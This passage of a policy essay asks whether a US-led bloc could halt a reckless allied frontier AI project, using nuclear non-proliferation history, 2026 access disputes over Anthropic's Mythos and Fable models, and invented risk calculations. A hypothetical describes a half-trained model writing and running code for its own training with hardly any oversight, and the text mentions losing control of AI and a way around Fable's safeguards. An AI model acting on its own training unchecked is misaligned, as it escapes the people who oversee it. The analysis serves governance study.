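In 2026 Washington also began to control access to AI models. On 7 April Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, also got access that month. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026).

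Anthropic then developed a stronger version, Mythos 5, and a related model with more safeguards, Fable 5, which it released to the public in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the order was issued because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and said other public models could do the same things. It had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

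Allies had little part in this decision and could do little about it. The EU lost access to Mythos within days of negotiating it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Some private companies, including Cisco and the cybersecurity firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Brussels then opened talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

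Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* takes this from a *Telegraph* report, which relied on an unnamed source close to Trump. Britain has reportedly denied the story. Nobody disputes that British hospitals, banks and researchers lost access without warning to a tool they were using.

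The administration relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all American. On 30 June it lifted the order altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. Fable was back worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

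ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September (The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Britain's access had meanwhile worsened. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI to test, although similar American bodies had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, says this was the first time the company had left AISI out. Anthropic reportedly made the choice itself, so an ally's access can depend on a company as well as on Washington. The decision may have been a one-off, as AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier.

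The June order was badly designed as a lever on allies. Penalties work better when an ally can avoid them by complying, as Miller argues about nuclear sanctions. No ally could have avoided this one. London and Brussels had done nothing to provoke it and had no terms to meet. They learned mainly that Washington could cut off a model they relied on, which is a reason to build their own. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and the order strengthened the argument for it. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order also undercut the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad.

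Its legal basis was also uncertain, because export lawyers doubted that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. The January 2025 rule had controlled exports of advanced models' weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, but the November 2026 rule repealed that control. Washington has detailed rules for chips, but for models it has relied mostly on individual orders and informal pressure.

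### What Washington has not asked partners to do

Two of these episodes involved safety in some form, but in neither did Washington tell a partner to slow a project down, or to add precautions because the project itself was dangerous. Microsoft's agreement with G42 covered responsible AI, but its text is not fully public and the main American worry was China. The June order responded to a possible flaw in a model's safeguards, but the model and its developer were American.

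Washington could have secretly asked a partner to stop a reckless AI project. American officials pressed Taiwan over its nuclear program in secret, and historians learned most of the details decades later. Washington has also had little reason to make such a request. Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe, so few partners have had a project that could prompt one. The record therefore shows that Washington can use chips to obtain other concessions, but not whether it could use them to stop a reckless project.

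The administration's safety checks at home are light. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks American developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that this is voluntary. Chatham House says the testing period reportedly fell from 90 days to 30 after lobbying.

Washington has pressed Europe to be less cautious about AI. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the administration still rejects the EU's rules. As the two sides prepared a technology dialogue in July 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". In the nuclear cases the patron usually worried about its ally's program, but in AI the United States has the most advanced projects in its bloc, and some of its allies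 want stricter rules than it does.

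## Whether a bloc leader could stop a dangerous AI project in a member state

There is no public record of a bloc leader trying to stop an ally's reckless AI project, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a company in an allied state is training a frontier model on 100,000 American-designed chips in a six-month run. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so this run could produce one. The ally's government has lent the company money because it wants a model that Washington can't cut off, as it cut off Anthropic's in June 2026.

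To save time, the company has skipped its tests for dangerous abilities. It lets the half-trained model write and run code for its own further training, with hardly anyone checking. It plans to publish the weights as soon as the run ends. The ally has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops.

### Allies with developers near the frontier

Few American allies could mount such a project today. According to Chatham House, most of the research, investment, computing power and talent for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Allied companies that train their own large models, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, have not matched the best American models. South Korea's government supports several national developers, including LG and SK Telecom. The UAE, a partner without a mutual defence treaty, pays for the Falcon models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters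 in London, but its parent company is American, so Washington could deal with that company at home.

This may change. Chatham House describes Britain, Israel, South Korea and the EU building AI industries that serve both civilian and military customers, helped by rising defence budgets and a fear of depending on foreign suppliers. Segal doubts that such countries will ever catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. An allied project is therefore more likely to be a year or two behind the frontier than at it. It could still be dangerous, because a model that matched Mythos could find and exploit software flaws no matter when it was built.

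### Finding the project

Washington would probably notice the data centre early. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that satellite images, electricity use and sales records can help locate them. The largest ones take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a company that hired many of them would also attract attention. In 1974 American officials worked out South Korea's plans in much the same way, from its purchases of reactors and a reprocessing plant.

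It is harder to learn that the company is careless. From outside, a data centre training an untested model looks like one training a well-tested model or answering customers' questions. American inspectors visited Taiwan's laboratories for years and still needed Colonel Chang to tell them what the work was for.

A private AI company would probably be easier to learn about than INER was, because its engineers change jobs and talk to former colleagues, and it has to advertise its progress to investors. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect commercial competition to keep major advances fairly visible, though they add that commercial work could also hide military work. Suppose that two months into the run, with four months left, an engineer tells the American embassy about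 the skipped tests.

### Agreeing that it is reckless

In 1975 American officials could point to a particular plant and ask Seoul to cancel it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that non-proliferation is much easier because hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, while AI has no such lines. This overstates how hard the lines were. The article says that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but Japan and France have both reprocessed power-reactor fuel, and South Korea said it wanted to do the same. Still, Washington and Seoul both knew what a reprocessing plant was and what it could make, whereas nothing in the invented company's data centre would distinguish it from a careful company's.

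The most common substitute is a limit on training compute. Barnett's plan would ban training runs that use more than a set amount and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Such a limit applies to careful and careless developers alike, and governments would have to keep lowering it as training methods improve. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a particular model will be. Barnett concedes that nobody knows before training what abilities a system will have, and that test results are hard to convert into a level of risk.

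The ally would also ask why American companies may train larger models, much as Seoul asked about Japan. Washington would need a better answer than it had in 1975, and the best one would be a list of precautions that the whole bloc, including American companies, had already accepted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a suitable rule from nuclear safety, under which developers must show that certain risks are below an agreed limit. Under that rule, Washington could point out that the company had not shown its model to be safe, without having to prove that it was dangerous. Without the rule, the two governments could easily spend the remaining four months arguing about the facts.

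### Choosing a lever

Cutting off cloud services would be the quickest way to stop a project. If the company rents its chips from an American provider, Washington could order the provider to end its service, and the training run would end that day. Anthropic shut off two models worldwide after an order of this kind, although the order's legal basis was doubtful.

If the company owns the chips, Washington can stop new deliveries, repairs and software support, but the installed chips will keep working for a good while. In this respect chips give Washington less leverage than reactor fuel, which runs out. Such a cutoff would hinder the company's next model more than its current one. Washington could also threaten the company's access to American customers, investors and models.

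Threatening to withdraw security protection is the strongest form of pressure and probably the least useful. Few allies would believe that the United States would withdraw its troops because a company had skipped some tests, and the threat would confirm the fear of dependence that led the ally's government to back the project. Lanoszka's advice to put pressure on the program itself applies well here, since the AI project runs on American technology.

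Seoul and Taipei ran their own weapons programs, so their leaders could end them. If a private company runs the AI project, its government might agree to a halt while the company moved its staff and files abroad. But Washington can also put pressure on the company directly, through its commercial interests. Vaynman and Volpe find that companies accept restrictive rules when certified products sell for more, when governments help with the cost, or when refusing would lose them customers. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it was shut out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

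Chinese models offer a partial alternative to a company that loses access to American ones. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that anyone may download it and use it commercially. The model is open-weight, meaning that its trained parameters are public, so the company could build on it and no government could take it back.

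Romania similarly used Western reactor sellers as leverage against Moscow, though it still needed the sellers to deliver. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India already keeping their options open between competing systems of AI rules by delaying, hedging and aligning selectively. An ally that fears China would be more reluctant to rely on Chinese chips or cloud services, which China could cut off, than on a free model it can inspect and run at home.

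### How long a chip cutoff would work

A chip cutoff weakens over time, even without smuggling, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls fast from year to year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

Training the best model keeps getting more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026, estimates that the costliest training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that frontier training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. But the cost of matching an existing model falls as developers find better methods and data.

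Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, estimates a faster fall for developers who are catching up, with the requirement halving about every two months.

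Chips improve too, with performance per dollar rising about 49 percent a year. Without a cutoff, a run that costs $300 million today would cost about $20 million in a year on Epoch AI's best guess, with a range of about $4 million to $100 million.

An ally cut off from better chips could still use better methods on the chips it had. The number of years before those chips sufficed would be the logarithm of the factor by which its compute fell short, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the compute requirement fell each year. If it had a tenth of the necessary compute and the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would wait one year. The table gives the wait in months for other cases.

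| Share of the necessary compute the ally has | Requirement falls 2× a year | Falls 10× a year | Falls 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| A tenth | 40 | 12 | 7 |
| A hundredth | 80 | 24 | 14 |

These waits may be too short for a country with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from a few methods that help most at large scale. In its experiments, the modern transformer design beat an older design by a factor of 6 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. An ally that could never do large runs would miss part of that gain. But the experiments were all tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them to models that used about 100,000 times more compute.

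Other evidence suggests that followers can move quickly. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Followers can also skip most of the leader's experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign competitors, despite years of American chip controls.

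A cutoff would therefore probably delay an ally with a tenth of the necessary compute by roughly one to three years, and an ally with nearly enough by a few months. Even a few months might be enough to run the skipped tests, but the delay would not stop the ally from eventually having such a model.

### Getting a halt

Washington would be asking for less than it asked of South Korea and Taiwan. Those two had to give up the bomb and the plants that could make its material, while the company could keep its model if it tested and secured it and didn't publish the weights. In terms of the stopping condition set out earlier, the ally loses little by complying. Washington can also offer rewards that directly address the problem, such as American testers, help with security and guaranteed access to American models. The guarantee would have to be firm, because the ally started the project after seeing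 how easily Washington withdrew such access.

Delay favours the ally, because a training run could finish while the governments were still negotiating. Seoul held out for four months before it gave up the French plant, which was soon enough only because construction had not begun. In the invented case, the run would be over by then. A better precedent is Taiwan in 1977, when Washington had the research reactor shut down first and then took most of the year to settle the terms for restarting it. In the AI case, Washington would ask for an immediate pause in training and then negotiate the precautions. The company could resume from its last saved copy of the model, so it would lose time and money but keep the work already done.

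An ally that Washington urgently needed could still refuse to stop its project, as Pakistan refused to stop its nuclear program in the 1980s. If the United States depended on the ally's chip factories, or on its ports during a crisis over Taiwan, U.S. officials would be tempted to accept vague promises about testing.

### Verifying the halt and preventing a restart

Suppose the ally agrees in time, and the company stops the run and says it has deleted the half-trained model. Washington has no way to confirm the deletion. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model over thousands of chips and save it at intervals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

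Stopping a project becomes much harder once training is complete. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, so inspectors would have to watch very small computers as well as large ones. In the nuclear cases, the most important factor was whether the ally already had bomb material. A finished model is the nearest equivalent, but unlike plutonium, it can be copied. The United States could ship Taiwan's spent fuel away and know that it was gone, but if the company publishes a model's weights, no later agreement with the ally will recover them.

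Checking that a large run has not resumed is more practical. Inspectors could monitor the data centre's chips and power use, although tools for distinguishing training from other work are still at an early stage. Barnett suggests switching the chips off as a last resort and letting inspectors confirm that they are off.

Vaynman and Volpe think such inspections will usually fail, because AI is in a "dead zone" where checking compliance would expose military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, learned little about a country's other forces or industries. The problem is smaller between allies, who already share many military secrets, but the company would be revealing its methods to a government whose own companies compete with it. West Germany had the same worry about the IAEA, and the superpowers addressed it by letting EURATOM do the inspections. A bloc could similarly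 use inspectors from a body that the ally helps to run.

The nuclear record helps least with preventing a restart. Washington stopped Taiwan permanently by removing its means of making a bomb. The closest equivalent would be removing the company's chips, but banks and hospitals can use the same chips, so the ally would lose far more than the ability to build a weapon. The engineers would also keep their knowledge, and each year they would need less compute to try again.

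Barnett proposes selling smaller buyers remote access to chips in a few large data centres instead of the chips themselves, and building location checks into new chips. These measures would let a bloc leader stop a second attempt quickly. They would also increase the dependence that made the ally want its own model, so the leader would have to offer access the ally trusted.

### Proposals that borrow from non-proliferation

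The best-known proposal of this kind is Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It recommends tracking advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. For rival great powers, it proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power watches the other's projects and threatens to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that threats of preventive attack are themselves dangerous, and favours mutual restraint and assurance.

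The strategy deals with rogue actors and rivals, so it offers little guidance on the hypothetical case, in which the project belongs to an ally. Chip tracking and intelligence would help Washington find the project. But sabotaging a treaty ally's data centre could do more harm to the alliance than the sanctions that Lanoszka and Miller debate.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is closer to what a patron needs. As Hatz describes it, participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly restrict non-members' access to chips. Members would therefore have something to lose, and the leader would have to follow the rules too. The main criticism is that such a club divides the world into privileged and excluded states, as the NPT did.

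Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, modelled partly on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members would agree on ways to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, such as digital watermarks, separate hardware and reasoning that people can check. The cartel would spread these standards through alliances by making compliance a condition of receiving military AI technology or security guarantees. This is nearly bloc discipline as the term is used here, but it aims to prevent deception about weapons rather than careless training. Vaynman and Volpe admit that the cartel would fail if one member could gain a large advantage by cheating secretly.

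They also doubt that one dominant state could set the rules alone, because AI is spread widely and lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials. They cite China's DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. That is good evidence about a large rival with its own chip industry, but weaker evidence about an ally that buys its chips from Nvidia and rents servers from Microsoft.

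Other proposals start with a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one that would forbid its members to develop superintelligence, and cites Article I of the NPT as a precedent. Barnett thinks such a system could begin with an agreement between the United States and China, "with each bringing in their respective allies", but warns that this becomes harder if more countries develop AI or fewer of them align clearly with either power.

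### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject this approach in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear technology matters mainly for weapons. AI also has no input that a few suppliers can withhold, as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, China is learning to make them, and better methods reduce the need for them. Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather build on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a widely used technology.

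Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, likewise expects advanced AI to follow the path of earlier information technologies more than that of nuclear weapons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI and nuclear weapons have similarly grave consequences, but warns that AI spreads so fast that treaties may be too slow.

Some of these objections matter less for restraining an ally than for a worldwide ban. A patron that wants a careless project paused does not need to keep chips out of every country for decades. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country a window of time, which is what the invented case requires. A bloc leader can also act faster than a treaty body, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The gradual value of AI may also help, because an ally that accepts a slower, safer model still gets most of the benefit,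 whereas a partly built nuclear bomb has no value.

The point about generality is harder to answer. An ally can do without nuclear reprocessing but not without computing, so broad cutoffs would badly hurt both sides and Washington would hesitate to use them. Their statement that AI is "not a weapon at all" looks weaker now, since Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for general release less than a year later.

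Hatz replies to the critics with a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that most uses of the analogy don't require the technologies to be alike. Writers use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn against approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear policy would work for AI. On that question Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

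Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives a reason not to be too fatalistic about falling costs. It reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected eight more states to be able to acquire the bomb by 1973, and many others to follow as its cost fell by a factor of two to five. Half of the eight never built one, and only two states outside the list, Pakistan and North Korea, have done so since. But Epoch AI's best guess is that the cost of matching a given AI model falls by more than that factor of two to five in a single year, so governments would have much less time to agree on rules.

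No one appears to have used the South Korean and Taiwanese cases specifically to argue about AI. Hatz discusses neither, and the works in the review deal mostly with the scientists of the 1940s, the failed plan for international control of atomic energy, the IAEA and arms control between the superpowers. Vaynman and Volpe come closest, since they draw on Gheorghe's work on nuclear suppliers and on Vaynman's own work with Coe, but they don't examine how a patron stopped a particular ally. Barnett treats it as plausible that the two great powers could get the allies to agree, but doesn't explain how.

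## Whether two AI blocs would be safer than many AI powers

The best argument for blocs is that they would leave fewer states acting independently. If ten states run their own frontier projects, one careless state is enough to cause a catastrophe, and none of them has much leverage over the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the danger of losing control of powerful AI grows as it spreads, because more actors can work at the frontier and a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange. If the same ten states formed two blocs, each leader could use access to chips, cloud services and markets to make its members take more care.

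Bargaining would be simpler too. Ten independent governments make 45 pairs, and in each pair both sides would want to check on the other. Two bloc leaders would only have to check on each other, if each could answer for its own members. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs, track AI chips to verify the cap and outlaw dangerous research. Under the proposal, the coalition would not need to include every country, as long as it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points to former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat.

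A commenter on MIRI's essay suggests a narrower bargain. The commenter argues that it would be very risky for the leading states to fight each other over artificial general intelligence (AGI), but much less risky for them to keep it from states further behind. Each leader could satisfy its allies by sharing the benefits and defending them against the other camp. The leaders would continue their own AGI projects, so the result depends heavily on how dangerous those projects are.

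### An invented calculation

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten independent powers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 percent, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

Now suppose the ten form two blocs, and the leaders' discipline cuts the risk from each of the eight members to 0.1 percent. If each leader's own yearly risk is p, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

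**1 − (1 − p)² × 0.999⁸**

| Each leader's yearly risk | Yearly chance of a catastrophe with two blocs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 4.7% |
| 3% | 6.7% |
| 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 6% | 12.3% |

If bloc leaders are no more dangerous than anyone else, two blocs would be much safer than ten independent powers. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be about 24 percent with two blocs, compared with 63 percent with ten powers. But the advantage disappears once each leader's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe passes about 4.5 percent.

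Better discipline would barely raise that limit, which would be only 4.9 percent even if the members were completely harmless. Weaker discipline would change it more. If the leaders could only halve their members' risk, to 0.5 percent each, the limit would fall to 3 percent.

### When the risks are linked

The calculation assumes that a catastrophe in one state does not change the likelihood of a catastrophe in another. That assumption is doubtful for AI. Developers copy each other's methods and build on the same open-weight models, so they may share a flaw that nobody has noticed.

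The 9.6 percent figure above assumes that the powers' risks are independent, which is close to the most favourable assumption for blocs. If no two powers ever failed in the same year, ten powers with a 1 percent annual risk each would have a total risk of 10 percent, only slightly higher. The more the risks overlap, the less it helps to reduce the number of careless powers. If half of each power's risk came from a shared cause, the total would be about 5.4 percent. If all ten powers always failed in the same years, the total would be only 1 percent, and blocs would be safer only if each leader's risk stayed below 1 percent.

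A single percentage for each power also combines different kinds of danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks and that making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only one of them. Some risks may even rise as others fall. For example, catastrophic misuse might become more likely if developers learned that a takeover by a misaligned AGI was unrealistic. A leader that made its members fix one kind of danger might therefore cut their total risk by much less than the tenfold assumed here.

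### The leaders' own projects

The most serious objection to blocs is that the strongest AI projects are in the United States and China, which would lead them. Each leader would restrain its allies' weaker projects but not its own. This mattered less in the nuclear cases, where an ally wanted a bomb the patron already had, and the main danger was not a catastrophic accident in the American weapons program. With frontier AI, the main danger could be an accident in a leader's own project.

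It is more realistic to assume that the leaders account for most of the risk even without blocs. Suppose each of the two leaders has a 4 percent yearly risk and each of the other eight powers has a 0.2 percent risk. The total yearly risk without blocs is then 9.3 percent. If bloc discipline cuts the eight members' risk tenfold, the total falls only to 8 percent. Rivalry between the blocs would cancel that gain if it raised each leader's risk from 4 to about 4.7 percent.

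Such an increase is easy to imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It calls this "global Russian roulette" when several powers take that risk. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a two-year race is about 5.1 percent a year.

Defenders of blocs can reply that the same two states would probably lead in a world of many powers, and would race there too. Falling training costs will also let more states build dangerous models, so disciplining allies should become more valuable with time. These are good points, but they show that discipline would be useful alongside the leaders' own restraint, not that it could replace it.

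### Rivalry and haste

A leader in a close race may also want its members to go faster. In the 1980s the United States let Pakistan's bomb program continue because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. Forethought, a research organisation, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use similar leverage, because the United States may not be able to beat China in AI without them. An ally that followed this advice could bargain for a share of the benefits, but also for less supervision.

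Pakistan's bomb mainly threatened India, but an AI system that its builders can't control could also harm the bloc leader. A leader that believes this has a selfish reason to be strict about AI, even with an ally it needs.

A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues helps show whether fewer competitors means less haste. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory would be, from 0 (as good as one's own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

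Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the front-runner has a lead of d and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly s − d. If it lets the front-runner win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. It will hold back only if s is no more than d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the front-runner can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without being overtaken. If enmity doubles to 0.8, that maximum falls to 0.25.

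Fewer competitors usually means a bigger lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/11 with ten competitors and 1/3 with two. At those average leads, two blocs would be less safe than ten powers only if they were nearly four times as hostile to each other. But this advantage comes entirely from the lead, and two real blocs might be almost level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a different model of two states and finds that a mutual race is most likely to be the only stable outcome when they are nearly level, even if both accept that it will probably end in ruin. A front-runner that is well ahead may prefer to pause.

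### Members that leave

A member that resents its leader's rules could join the other bloc, and China has been recruiting. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Most of these countries were never likely to build a frontier model, but a state with more capable developers could also partner with China.

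A country that switches blocs does little harm if the new bloc's leader is as strict as the old one's. Coe and Vaynman say the superpowers' nuclear cooperation depended on this condition, since each would police its own side only if the other did too. If Beijing offered chips with less scrutiny, Washington would have to relax its own rules or lose members of its bloc.

It would be worse if a member left to build frontier AI alone, as France did with the bomb. In the first calculation, with each leader at 1 percent, one member that leaves and returns to a 1 percent risk raises the total from 2.8 to 3.6 percent. If losing its protector makes it hurry and its risk rises to 3 percent, the total doubles to 5.6 percent. Few states could leave soon, because they would need a large supply of chips that neither leader controlled. But a leader that enforces its rules too harshly could drive out a slightly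 careless member and make it much more careless.

### What happened in 43 games

There is little evidence about how people would behave in such a world. Some comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

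Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep these choices secret. If more than one team deploys the final technology, each of them rolls dice separately for safety, and a single failure usually leads to a bad ending. The calculation above has the same structure.

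Blocs typically formed along national lines. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat and planned together without being told to. American companies also sided with Washington, but they deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did and usually wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. This is a reason for caution about the bloc argument, because a leader that can't control its own companies will struggle to control an ally's.

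The blocs were often dangerous to each other. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the front-runner from finishing. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. No team delayed the final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Games went better when the states coordinated early, or paused before they reached the most advanced systems.

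The calculation leaves out attacks like these. If each leader's own risk is 1 percent, rivalry could add a yearly chance of catastrophic war of up to about 7 percent before two blocs became as dangerous as ten powers. That margin is large, but it shrinks quickly as the leaders' own risk rises.

The games are weak evidence about alliances. No team played an allied government, so nobody could test whether a bloc leader would discipline an ally. In early trials, the designers added teams with no advanced AI research and no authority over those doing it, but these teams seldom affected the outcome much. The designers also partly built the blocs into the game by giving each government a company from its own country. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, drew the lessons largely from memory, and only 17 of the 43 games had written reports. Most players came from Britain, the United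 States or elsewhere in Europe. Many had a professional interest in AI risk, which makes their failure to delay deployment more striking.

### Attlee goes to Washington

If the leaders' own projects are the main danger, somebody has to restrain the leaders, as allies have tried to do before. On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman's remarks at a press conference gave the impression that he was considering using the atomic bomb in China. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington, and the two men held six meetings in five days, according to their communiqué in the Truman Library (1950).

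A position paper had advised Truman to make no commitment that would restrict American action. But on 7 December he told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. *Memorandum for the Record*, by Jessup and Arneson, reports that Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down".

The promise lasted a day. On 8 December Truman's advisers helped him word the communiqué. One of them, Robert Lovett, recalled that the wartime Quebec Agreement had required British consent before the United States used the bomb. This had greatly disturbed members of Congress, he said, and Washington had negotiated an end to it in January 1948. The new text said only that Truman hoped he would never need to use the bomb and would keep Attlee informed, according to the New Zealand Press Association's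 *Meeting Communist Threat*. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British kept it in their own files but removed it from the copy they gave Washington.

Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, complained in parliament that Attlee's statement added little to the communiqué (Hansard, 1950). *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) describes how British governments kept asking for a formal agreement on consultation, while Washington insisted on keeping the decision to itself. Attlee got a hearing but no veto, though Time's *Agreeing to Disagree* credited his visit with delaying a firmer statement of American policy.

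The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, at a time when British scientists were joining the American bomb project. Britain gave up the veto when Washington needed its help less. An ally that wants a say over a bloc leader's AI would do best to ask while it still supplies something the leader can't easily replace.

### Allies' hold on chips

American allies supply much of the hardware used for advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes into them. Together, the three governments could slow American AI development a good deal by restricting these exports.

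America's allies would find it hard to use their control over the chip supply against the United States. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, and in the *Intelligence Rising* simulation game, a break in the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the world less stable. ASML depends on American parts, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Cutting off only the United States would also help China catch up, which most of these allies would dislike even more than an American race to build advanced AI. The threat would be more believable as part of a demand that the United States and China accept the same limits.

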